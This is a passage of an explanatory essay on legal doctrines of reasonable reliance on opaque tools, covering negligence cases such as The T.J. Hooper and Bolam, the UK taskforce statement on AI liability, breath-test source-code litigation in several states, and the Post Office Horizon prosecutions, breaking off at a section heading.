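# Legal doctrines of reasonable reliance on tools and what they imply for AI oversight

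## What the law asks of someone who relies on a tool

Reasonable reliance means acting on a tool's output in a way the law accepts as careful, even if the output turns out to be wrong. Courts had to judge reliance on tools long before computers, in disputes over ships' barometers for example, and they now do so for breath testers, medical software and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these tools are opaque instruments, meaning that the person using them cannot see or follow how they produce an answer. No single statute or doctrine covers reliance on tools, and the rules are spread across negligence, product liability, the law of evidence and the regulation of particular professions and machines.

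Suppose a nurse puts a patient's blood sample into an analyser. The nurse cannot see how the machine works and has no other way to measure potassium at the desk. The screen shows a normal potassium level, and the nurse sends the patient home. But the true level is dangerously high, and the patient's heart stops that night.

The family's most likely claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someto whom that care is owed. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists four things a claimant in England must establish: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the loss, and the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. Nobody would dispute that a clinic owes its patients a duty, so the argument would be about whether the clinic or the nurse breached the standard of care, the level of care against which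 a court judges conduct. A wrong reading does not prove a breach, because the court looks at what the nurse and the clinic knew and could have done at the time: whether anyone had serviced the machine, whether the patient's symptoms were inconsistent with the reading, and whether a careful nurse would have repeated the test. Even if the nurse was careless not to repeat the test, a claim based on that failure would not succeed if the same analyser would have produced the same wrong figure again, because the failure would not have caused the harm.

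The family might instead sue the manufacturer under product liability, which holds a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product. In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes this liability strict, so the claimant need not prove carelessness. The dispute is then about the analyser rather than the nurse. This route is narrow for software. A&O Shearman report that the Act will generally apply only where AI forms part of a physical product, and that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the position. The European Union has already widened its definition of a product to include software and AI systems, but Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects the new wording to cause difficulty and even confusion (*Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

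Admissibility is a separate matter. It determines whether a court will consider a piece of evidence at all, not how much weight the evidence gets. Rule 702 governs the admissibility of expert testimony in American federal courts. A judge ruling on the analyser's printout has weeks to think and experts from both sides, while the nurse had only a minute, so a court might exclude a reading that the nurse was right to act on.

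### Tugs without working radios

Claimants sometimes argue that the user should have had a better tool, and the usual authority on that is an American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper*.

On 7 March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the refuge harbour at the Delaware breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in good weather. By noon the next day both tows had run into a gale near Atlantic City, and on 10 March the last barge in each tow sank, after the tugs had taken off the crews. The owners of the coal and barges blamed the tugs, among others, for not taking shelter.

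In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), first considered the instruments the masters did have. They would have been liable for ignoring barometer readings or the look of the weather. But the barometer had shown only normal fluctuations up to midnight on 8 March, and the only worrying sign was a ring around the moon. On that evidence, Coxe found that neither master had been careless in carrying on.

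Four other tugs with similar tows had left the Virginia Capes the same afternoon, and all four put in at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified, and each had received a radio weather report that day. A government station at Arlington broadcast forecasts every morning and evening. The *Hooper* had a radio too, but it belonged to her master and was practically useless. The *Montrose* had a home-made set that was no better, and her master admitted that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard the reports. Coxe concluded that the negligence charge failed unless the tugs had a duty to carry working radios. He found that they did, in large part because nearly all coastal tugs had radios by then, 90 per cent of them by one captain's estimate.

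Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeal court in New York, upheld the result but rejected that finding. Hand (1932) wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and that the rest relied on their crews, to the extent they relied on anything. Coxe seems to have counted the radios aboard, and Hand the owners who provided them. On Hand's count there was no general custom for the tug owner to have broken, but he held that this was not a defence. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he reasoned, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts have the last word on what care requires. A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned of dangers that a master towing half a mile of heavy barges could not learn about any other way.

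The ruling is somewhat narrower than its reputation suggests. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so Hand found no custom either way. His remark that even universal neglect cannot excuse certain omissions therefore went further than the case required. Formally, the tugs were liable because they were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, and not because their masters had navigated badly. The barges were unseaworthy as well, and Coxe divided the damages between the two owners. Later courts have nonetheless cited the case for the general rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle it.

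The case also shows that there can be a duty to listen to a forecast that is imperfect and that nobody aboard can check. The evening bulletin that the two tugs missed predicted "fresh to strong" winds, and the gale reached fifty-six miles an hour. Hand still thought a prudent master would have acted on the bulletin. The owner can also be liable for not providing a better instrument, even if the crew acted carefully on every instrument they had.

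### Hand's formula, with numbers

Fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand offered a way to weigh how much a precaution helps against the burden of taking it. The barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a deckhand and a harbourmaster carelessly readjusted her lines. She struck a tanker's propeller, leaked and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the evening before and nobody knew she was leaking.

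Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against a barge breaking away depends on the probability that it will (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand applied this reasoning to the owner of the *Anna C*, who should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore recovered only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. He put no figures into the formula, and he left open whether custom might determine if an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

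Suppose, using invented figures, that the clinic runs 5,000 potassium tests a year on an old analyser that gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 20,000 tests, and that each such reading causes £400,000 of harm. The clinic can expect a quarter of an accident a year, or £100,000 of harm. A newer analyser errs once in 100,000 tests, which lowers the expected harm to £20,000 a year, but it costs £30,000 a year more to run. The clinic should compare that extra cost with the £80,000 of harm the newer analyser would prevent each year, not with the full £100,000. Because the harm prevented is greater than the extra cost, the clinic should buy the newer analyser.

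Double-checking works the same way. Suppose a repeat test by a different method costs £6.

| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Yearly harm avoided | Does care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old analyser | £30,000 | £80,000 | Yes |
| Keep the old analyser and repeat every test, catching 60% of errors | £30,000 | £60,000 | Yes, if the clinic has not replaced it |
| Use the new analyser and repeat every test, catching all errors | £30,000 | £20,000 | No |
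| Use the new analyser and repeat only the 200 results that do not fit the patient's symptoms, catching half of all errors | £1,200 | £10,000 | Yes |

The less reliable an instrument is, the greater the duty to check it. With the better instrument, repeating every test is a waste of effort even if the repeats are perfect, but repeating only the odd-looking results takes little effort and catches many errors. A result that does not fit the symptoms is a red flag, a sign that should make a careful person doubt an output and look further. On these figures, a nurse does nothing wrong by trusting an unremarkable reading, but is at fault for accepting a strange one without checking it.

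The weakest part of the calculation is P. The clinic can know that the analyser errs once in 20,000 tests only if someone has tested it for accuracy. Looking at the analyser, or even using it for a year, would not reveal that rate. Without such testing, P is a guess, and the formula's result is no more reliable than that guess.

### When a profession sets the standard

English law protects professionals more than Hand protected the tug owner, under a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without muscle relaxants and with little physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.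 The jury found for the hospital. Courts have since applied the test to other professions.

Read alone, *Bolam* comes close to letting a profession set the standard by which its members are judged. The House of Lords qualified it in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital. The doctor on call did not attend, but said that she would not have put a breathing tube into him even if she had. The experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject a body of expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. In practice, the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. He expected opinions to fail this test only rarely, and the opinion of the hospital's experts passed.

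Under *Bolitho*, English judges have a limited form of the power Hand claimed. American courts have occasionally used the full power against doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye specialists negligent for not giving a patient under forty a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not require one at that age.

In the nurse's case, the English test is whether responsible clinicians would act on the analyser's reading without repeating it, and why. A published error rate and a maintenance record would give the practice a logical basis. Under *Bolitho*, a judge can find against them if their only reason is that everyone on the ward trusts the machine.

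### The UK statement on AI harms

Very few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the fullest account of how these tests apply to AI comes from a body that is not a court. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which promotes the use of English law for new technology and which Vos chairs, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, as Fountain Court Chambers reported in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The text, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, deals with harm that nobody set out to cause. The drafters define AI by its autonomy. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor in the expert group they consulted, explains that this takes in an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and a user's limited control, in Whittaker's *Who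 is liable if AI goes wrong?*

Even so, the drafters do not propose a new standard of care. "AI, in a professional's hands, is a tool," they write, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, and whether and how to use it is the same question as for any other tool. Professionals are still judged by what a reasonable body of the profession would have done, which is in substance the *Bolam* test. According to A&O Shearman, the drafters think a professional would likely be in breach for failing to investigate a system before using it, especially a new one or one from an untested provider, failing to check that it suits the task, or failing to oversee its outputs. A professional should also have an adequate understanding of the system. For lawyers, that includes being able to explain to a client how the AI helps, according to the barrister Anirudh Mandagere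 in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). Telling the client about the AI does not excuse careless use of it.

The conclusion that drew most notice is that a professional may be negligent for not using AI, if a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used it. The drafters' examples include a solicitor who never mentions that software could help review a mass of documents and an auditor who does not use AI to find anomalies among more transactions than anyone could read, according to Legal Cheek (2026). They also mention a radiologist who leaves an accurate tumour-detection tool unused. This resembles *The T.J. Hooper*, but *Bolam* makes the claim harder to win in England. Hand could say that the tug owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others too slack. An English claimant has to show that no responsible body of the profession would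 still work without the tool, or that those who do cannot defend it logically. A&O Shearman are doubtful for a related reason. They think the professional should be free to choose where several tools would do the job properly, and they expect liability mainly where the choice could have made a major difference to the outcome.

The drafters also considered who is liable when a tool fails even though its user was careful. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, meaning liable without personal fault, but not for an AI system's, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. If an employee uses AI carelessly, the employer is liable in the ordinary way. Someone with a non-delegable duty, however, stays liable even after giving the task to someone or something else. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers owe one to staff. In the drafters'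 example, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool and a fault in the tool harms a patient. A&O Shearman report that the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says the drafters added this analysis after public consultation. Reasonable reliance therefore gives an institution only limited protection, because it answers a claim of negligence and the patient may not need to prove negligence.

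When a defendant's own breach has left a gap in the evidence, English courts may read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the drafters would extend this approach to a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable but did not.

The statement does not bind any court. Whittaker notes that judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, and Mishcon de Reya expect this one to be persuasive. Until a court tests it in a contested case, it is best read as a well-informed prediction of how courts will rule, and the part about failing to use AI is probably the least certain.

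### Why a tool is opaque, and what can justify trusting it

In a 2016 article on machine-learning systems, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The maker may keep the workings secret to protect its business. The workings may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the maker's engineers, as with a large model trained on data. Or the workings may be clear to a specialist but not to the person using the tool. A single tool can be opaque in all three ways.

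The cause matters because the remedies differ. A court can overcome trade secrecy by ordering the maker to show its code to an independent expert. That order helps little when the problem is complexity, because the expert may read every line and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. Training or a phone call to someone qualified may make up for a user's lack of expertise, but it won't reveal a trade secret. Mandagere reports that, for software developed through machine learning, the UKJT's drafters expect courts to focus on the data that went into it and on how the developers tested its output.

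A person can have grounds for trusting an instrument without seeing inside it. The most direct way is to check the output, as when the nurse repeats the test by another method or compares the figure with the patient's condition. This catches individual errors, but it takes time and requires an independent way to get the answer, and people often use a tool because they don't have one. Validation means testing an instrument against known answers to establish how often it errs in a stated use. It supplies the P in Hand's formula. A laboratory might run a thousand samples of known potassium content through the analyser and count the mistakes. The resulting error rate applies to the use tested, so a rate established on adults may be wrong for newborn babies. It also describes the model of analyser, not the particular machine on the ward. That machine also needs calibration, which means checking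 and adjusting it against a reference so that its readings stay accurate.

Most users do neither and rely on someone else's certification, such as a regulator's approval, a maker's test report or an inspector's sticker. The tug masters who sheltered in 1928 were mostly in this position. They could check the sky and the barometer, but they trusted the forecast mainly because a government station had issued it. Relying on certification takes the user little effort, and it is often the only ground available. But certification is only as reliable as the testing behind it, so a user who never asks what the certifier tested, or for which use, may have little basis for relying on the tool.

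Rules about AI rely most heavily on checking outputs, usually under the name of human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can question, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and the UKJT thinks a professional who omits it is likely to be negligent. Its value depends on the person disagreeing with the machine when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine misses, therefore reduces the benefit of checking in Hand's comparison. In the clinic with the old analyser, repeating every test prevented £60,000 of harm a year because the repeats caught 60 per cent of the errors. If staff who have seen the first result tend to explain away a second one that differs, and the catch rate falls to 20 per cent, the same work prevents only £20,000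 of harm a year and still costs £30,000.

Workload can have the same effect on people with no such bias. Vos gives the example of a judge with 1,000 machine-recommended decisions to approve, and thinks economic and time pressure will inevitably lead the judge to approve them. The root cause, in his view, is that an AI system can produce its advice far faster than a judge can check it.

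## Breath-test machines and access to their source code

A New Jersey driver with 0.08 per cent or more alcohol in the blood is guilty of drunk driving, even if they were driving well. The proof is usually a number printed by a machine at the police station. Neither the officer who runs the test nor the judge who sees the printout can see how the machine works out that number. Under a 1951 law, a high reading only created a presumption of drunkenness, which the court accepted unless the driver produced evidence against it. Since 1983, a reading at or over the limit has been enough to convict.

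### Radar and the first breath testers

The traditional American test for new scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the result of an early lie detector. Whoever offers the evidence has to show that scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method as reliable. The test does not require unanimous agreement or an infallible method.

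Courts do not usually repeat that inquiry for every defendant. In *Honeycutt v. Commonwealth* (1966), a speeding case, Kentucky's highest court treated the accuracy of properly built and operated radar as settled. The police still had to show that the particular unit was accurate, for instance by using a tuning fork that produces the same signal as a car at a known speed. The officer needed enough training to set up, test and read the unit, but did not have to understand how radar works. The court thought a few hours of instruction would normally be enough.

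New Jersey set similar conditions for breath-test machines in *Romano v. Kimmelman* (1984). The prosecution had to prove that the machine was in working order and had passed its inspections, that the operator held a certificate, and that the test followed the official procedure.

### How the Alcotest measures alcohol

By the early 2000s, New Jersey could no longer get parts for its old breath testers and began replacing them with the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger. Twenty drivers from Middlesex County challenged the new machine, which led to the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

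The officer first watches the suspect for twenty minutes, because alcohol left in the mouth would raise the reading. The machine then measures vapour from a solution of known strength, 0.10 per cent, and continues only if the result is between 0.095 and 0.105. The suspect blows into a chamber, where the machine shines infrared light through the breath and calculates the alcohol from how much light the breath absorbs. A fuel cell then oxidises the alcohol in a small part of the same breath, and the machine calculates a second figure from the electricity this produces.

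The software estimates blood alcohol from breath alcohol on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The court found that this underestimates blood alcohol for the vast majority of people and overestimates it for a very small number.

The suspect blows again at least two minutes later, which makes four readings in all. If they agree closely enough, the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. If they don't, the suspect gives a third breath.

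### The fight over the code

The defendants argued that nobody could know whether the Alcotest's calculations were right without its source code, the text that programmers write to tell a machine what to do. Draeger said the code was its property and refused to disclose it, even though Michael Patrick King, the retired judge whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence, proposed an order to keep it confidential. King held four months of hearings without the code and found the machine reliable, subject to changes.

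Draeger joined the case only after that report. In April 2007 the court sent the matter back so that the defendants could have the code analysed. The two sides could not agree on one independent software firm, so each chose its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

The defendants' expert counted thousands of programming errors, most of which the court attributed to style. Draeger's own expert identified one serious error. When a suspect gave three breaths, the software had six readings to compare but reserved space for only four. It lost the second fuel-cell reading, and if that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

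Suppose, with invented figures, that the three breaths give these readings:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The first breath does not agree with the others, so the correct result is the lowest reading from the second and third, 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07. The faulty software would miss that reading, use 0.081 and report 0.08, so an innocent driver would be found guilty.

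The reviewers also learned that Draeger had switched off a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. Near the end of his testimony, a Draeger programmer revealed that the software sometimes raised the fuel-cell reading to compensate for the cell's age, by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements, which Draeger had advertised as completely independent. Neither firm had noticed this adjustment in the code. The court accepted that the adjustment was scientifically sound.

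The most troubling problem was a deliberate setting. A trial judge in an earlier case had misstated how far the readings could differ, in effect doubling the permitted range. The official in charge of the programme knew the judge's arithmetic was wrong, but the State had Draeger reprogram the machines to use the wider range, partly because so many tests had required a third breath. After the change, a third breath was almost never required.

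The court worked through an example with readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, and the proper range extends 0.005 either side of it, from 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls outside that range, so the suspect should have given a third breath sample. Under the doubled range, the machine would have accepted all four readings and reported 0.08.

### Why the court admitted the readings

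The court held that the Alcotest was reliable enough because it measured known solutions accurately and because, of the disputed features in the code, only the lost reading could produce a wrong report. That reading still appeared on the printout, so someone could recalculate the result by hand. The court attached these conditions:

| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The State rechecks every two-breath result against the proper range, and the court excludes those that fail | Readings that disagree too much to trust |
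| The State recalculates every three-breath result | The lost fuel-cell reading |
| Draeger corrects the software and switches error detection back on | The same faults in future tests |
| Technicians recalibrate each machine every six months, not once a year | Ageing fuel cells |
| Women over sixty may give a smaller breath sample | Treating someone who cannot blow hard enough as refusing the test |
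| Only Draeger can change the software, each printout shows the version, and the State gives specific public notice of changes | Unannounced changes, such as the doubled range |
| The State discloses twelve documents on testing and calibration, and puts three core records in evidence | A faulty machine of a sound type |
| The operator is available to testify | Mistakes during the test, such as cutting short the twenty-minute wait |
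| The State keeps a central database of results that defendants can use | Faults that show up only across many tests |
| Draeger offers training to defence lawyers and their experts | Lawyers who cannot recognise a problem |

Enforcing these conditions proved harder. In 2013, lawyers for 20 people complained that the State had neither revised the software nor built the database as ordered. The court rejected the challenge, holding that the test was reliable and the database satisfactory (Insurance Journal, *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest*, 2013).

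### When testing is enough

Other courts refused to order disclosure. A Florida appeal court held in *Moe v. State* (2006) that prosecutors did not have to hand over the manufacturer's code, which they did not possess. In *State v. Bastos* (2008), another Florida appeal court said that defendants would first have to point to discrepancies in how the machine behaved. This is hard to do because a driver usually sees only one printout.

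Minnesota's Supreme Court took a middle position in *State v. Underdahl* (2009). It refused the code to a driver who had offered no evidence that it mattered, but allowed access to a second driver who had filed expert material, including a report on the faults in New Jersey's code. Reviewers found errors in the Minnesota machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000, but a district judge ruled that they did not impair its accuracy, according to the Star Tribune's *Faulty breath test may have compromised DWI charges*. The state's Supreme Court agreed in 2012 that the machine was reliable, which sent more than 4,000 cases back to the lower courts, as MPR News' *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012) reported. Defendants have since made similar requests for the code of DNA programs.

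The argument against disclosing source code relies on black-box testing, which checks a machine's results without examining its inner workings. If the machine repeatedly measures known samples correctly, how it produces those results may hardly matter. The New Jersey court saw "rather considerable force" in this argument. Black-box testing also lets a manufacturer keep its trade secrets.

The reply is that testing misses rare faults. Suppose a fault spoils one test in 2,000. A laboratory that runs 500 known samples has a 78 per cent chance of missing it, and would need about 6,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Minnesota's police run about 19,000 breath tests a year, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *DataMaster updates*, so the same fault would spoil nine or ten of them a year.

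More test runs would not necessarily have revealed the error that caused New Jersey's machine to lose a reading. The error affected results only when there was a third breath sample, and a machine testing a steady solution would rarely need one. A tester could have forced a third sample by feeding the machine very different concentrations, but would have had to think of doing so, and reading the code shows testers which conditions to try.

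Code review can also miss problems, as both firms did with the fuel-cell adjustment. New Jersey's experience supports doing both kinds of review, at least where a reading alone is enough to convict. According to *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010), the State's contract with Draeger barred it from reverse-engineering the machine, so it may not have been able to investigate for itself. However, neither kind of review would reveal that a particular machine was badly calibrated.

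### A skipped thermometer

To calibrate an Alcotest, a technician heats solutions of known strength and has the machine measure the vapour. A warmer solution gives off more alcohol, roughly 6 or 7 per cent more for each degree Celsius, so New Jersey's procedure required the technician to check the temperature with a thermometer whose accuracy could be traced to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

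If the solution is half a degree too cool and no other check detects the error, its vapour contains about 3 per cent less alcohol than the label implies. A machine adjusted to match the label then reads every breath about 3 per cent too high. A later control test would give about 0.103, within the permitted range, and a driver whose true level was 0.078 would get a printout of 0.08.

Marc Dennis, a state police coordinator, calibrated breath-test machines in five counties. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Cassidy*, prosecutors indicted him in 2016, alleging that he had skipped the thermometer check and falsely certified that he had followed the procedure. The State identified 20,667 cases with breath samples from machines calibrated without the thermometer. More than 13,000 of those cases had ended in a finding of guilt, by trial or plea (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2019).

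In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that results from breath-test machines calibrated without the thermometer check were inadmissible. The court did not have to find that any particular reading was wrong, because the prosecution has to show that the machine was working properly, and it could not do that without the check.

The twelve documents that *Chun* required did not prevent this. They included a calibration report for the thermometer, although the State had objected to putting most of the list in evidence, dismissing those documents as "tests of tests." But a report that the thermometer was accurate does not show that anyone used it, and a reader cannot tell from a certificate alone whether it is false.

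### Withheld records in Massachusetts

Massachusetts used a later model, the Alcotest 9510. In 2017 a trial judge, Robert Brennan, found that the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing had not used a scientifically reliable method to certify the machines between June 2012 and September 2014. His ruling covered 535 consolidated cases, and he estimated that another 2,000 to 3,000 were on hold, according to *Decision casts doubt on ‘thousands’ of OUI cases* (2017). He let prosecutors try to show, case by case, that a particular machine had been reliable.

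Brennan did not have the full record. The office had given defence lawyers records of successful calibrations but withheld hundreds showing that machines had failed. Drivers therefore lacked the evidence they needed to challenge their readings, and many pleaded guilty without knowing it existed.

In 2013, Lindsay Hallinan registered 0.23 on a breath test, almost three times the limit, and conceded that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict her. A decade later, in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, created a presumption of egregious government misconduct for drivers in her position. Arizmendi puts the number of affected drivers, tested between 2011 and 2019, at about 27,000.

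The Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* explains that drivers who rely on the presumption to overturn a conviction must also show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known about the misconduct. In *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the denial of a new trial to a man who had pleaded guilty in 2017.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

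Minnesota's current machine, the DataMaster, checks itself in every test against a cylinder of gas with a known alcohol content. In September 2025 the state's crime bureau learned that some operators had entered the wrong content after changing a cylinder, so their machines had been comparing readings with the wrong figure. The bureau recalculated the affected results and found them accurate, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate* (2025). It could recalculate them because the correct cylinder values were still available, whereas in New Jersey nobody had taken the missing temperature readings. The Minnesota bureau has since taken over all cylinder changes from local officers.

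A few months earlier, in a case brought by a driver, Derek Knapp, the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2025) had held that the State at first needed to show only that a certified operator had given the DataMaster test and that the machine had passed its diagnostic checks. Knapp then had to produce evidence that the result was unreliable, and he had none. That may no longer be the law. Keller (2026) reports in *Minnesota Supreme Court clarifies rules on breathalyzer test results* that the state's Supreme Court issued a ruling on 12 November 2026 that will change how courts decide whether to admit breath tests.

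A driver can hardly produce such evidence without access to the machine. English courts likewise presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Ireland has moved towards giving drivers access to the machines. In March 2025 Judge Catherine Staines ruled that defendants may apply for a full inspection of the Evidenser machines in police stations. Prosecutors challenged the ruling, and in August 2026 the High Court found no error in it, according to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026). The decision may affect dozens of other drivers who are contesting their convictions, according to McCarthaigh's *DPP loses challenge to court order allowing convicted drink-driver to examine breathalyser* (2026).

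## The Post Office Horizon system and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly, whereas in New Jersey the prosecution has to prove that a breath tester was in working order. The English presumption helped the Post Office convict hundreds of people who had probably not taken any money.

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches of the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed. Every stamp sold and pension paid went through a Horizon terminal, and the software calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and entered the total. If it was below Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. The contract made sub-postmasters liable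 for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their staff, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall.

### False shortfalls

Horizon reported a shortfall when a branch had less cash than the system's figure, which could happen because cash was missing or because the figure was too high. In October 2015 a sub-postmistress at Dalmellington, in Scotland, scanned in a pouch containing £8,000. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it, and Horizon recorded a new delivery for each of the four presses. The accounts showed £32,000 coming in, but she had only £8,000, so Horizon reported a £24,000 shortfall. Fujitsu looked for similar cases and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over five years.

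An older fault is named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. One terminal sometimes did not show what staff had just recorded on another, so they could enter the same transfer of cash twice. Horizon's records then included cash that did not exist. A Fujitsu support engineer noted in 2006 that this had been going on for years and affected several sites most weeks.

Horizon still got the great majority of accounts right, but that is weak evidence that it was right about the accounts that ended up in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches each submit an account every month and that a bug creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters cause another 30 large shortfalls a year, the bug causes nearly a third of those that an investigator sees, even though the software handles 99.99 per cent of accounts correctly.

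### From a shortfall to a conviction

A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall had few choices: pay it, ask the Post Office for more time to pay, or enter a cash total that matched Horizon's figure and hope the error would correct itself. Anyone who chose the last had signed a false account, which is a crime even if no money is missing.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a £2,000 shortfall, which doubled as she followed the instructions. The total eventually reached about £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money, and it also required her not to blame Horizon.

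English law lets private bodies bring prosecutions, and the Post Office did so with its own investigators and lawyers. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it was also the customer for whom Fujitsu ran the software. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those cases.

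The Post Office also sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, after he refused to pay about £26,000. He represented himself in the High Court in 2007. The judge treated his signed accounts as binding unless he could show they were wrong, and found that Horizon had worked properly. Castleton went bankrupt after the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

Appeals had cleared only about 100 people by early 2024. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without a judge reviewing any of them. The Act covers theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act. Parliament accepted that a blanket law would probably clear some guilty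 people. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that a Northumberland postmistress had just received the letter about her quashed conviction, nearly thirty years after her prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026).

### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, a party who wanted to use a computer printout in an English criminal trial had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the printout inaccurate because of improper use of the computer, and that the computer had been operating properly at all material times or that any fault had not affected the printout's accuracy (section 69, quoted in UK Government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

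The courts made it easy to prove that a computer was working. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective prove that a shop's tills were working without having to understand the computer behind them, because she knew how the tills were used and had seen no sign of trouble.

The Law Commission nonetheless concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. The barrister Stephen Mason reports in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that the Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office had both wanted section 69 repealed. The repeal took effect in 2000 and left in place the common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were in order, which the Commission took to cover computers. Mason recounts that he began attacking this presumption after it came up in closing speeches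 when he represented a bank customer, Mr Job, against the Halifax.

In a Horizon prosecution the rule worked like this:

1. The Post Office produced the Horizon figures and a cash count that fell short of them.
2. The court presumed that Horizon had been working properly, so the shortfall counted as real money.
3. The sub-postmaster had to point to some evidence of a fault. In theory a little was enough, and the Post Office would then have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable.
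4. The useful evidence was in Fujitsu's error records. A sub-postmaster saw only a screen and some printouts, and from the counter a software fault looked exactly like missing cash.
5. The sub-postmaster could get those records only if the Post Office disclosed them. Prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose material that might undermine their case, but the Post Office decided what met that description.
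6. Without the records the presumption stood, and the court had only theft, dishonest accounts or incompetence left to explain the loss.

The Law Commission had seen the difficulty at the third step, and asked how realistic it was to expect a defendant to produce evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would ask very little of a defendant who could not be expected to produce more, and would not convict merely because the defence had not produced evidence it could not obtain. This was a prediction, and nothing in the law required judges to act that way.

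### What Bates v Post Office uncovered

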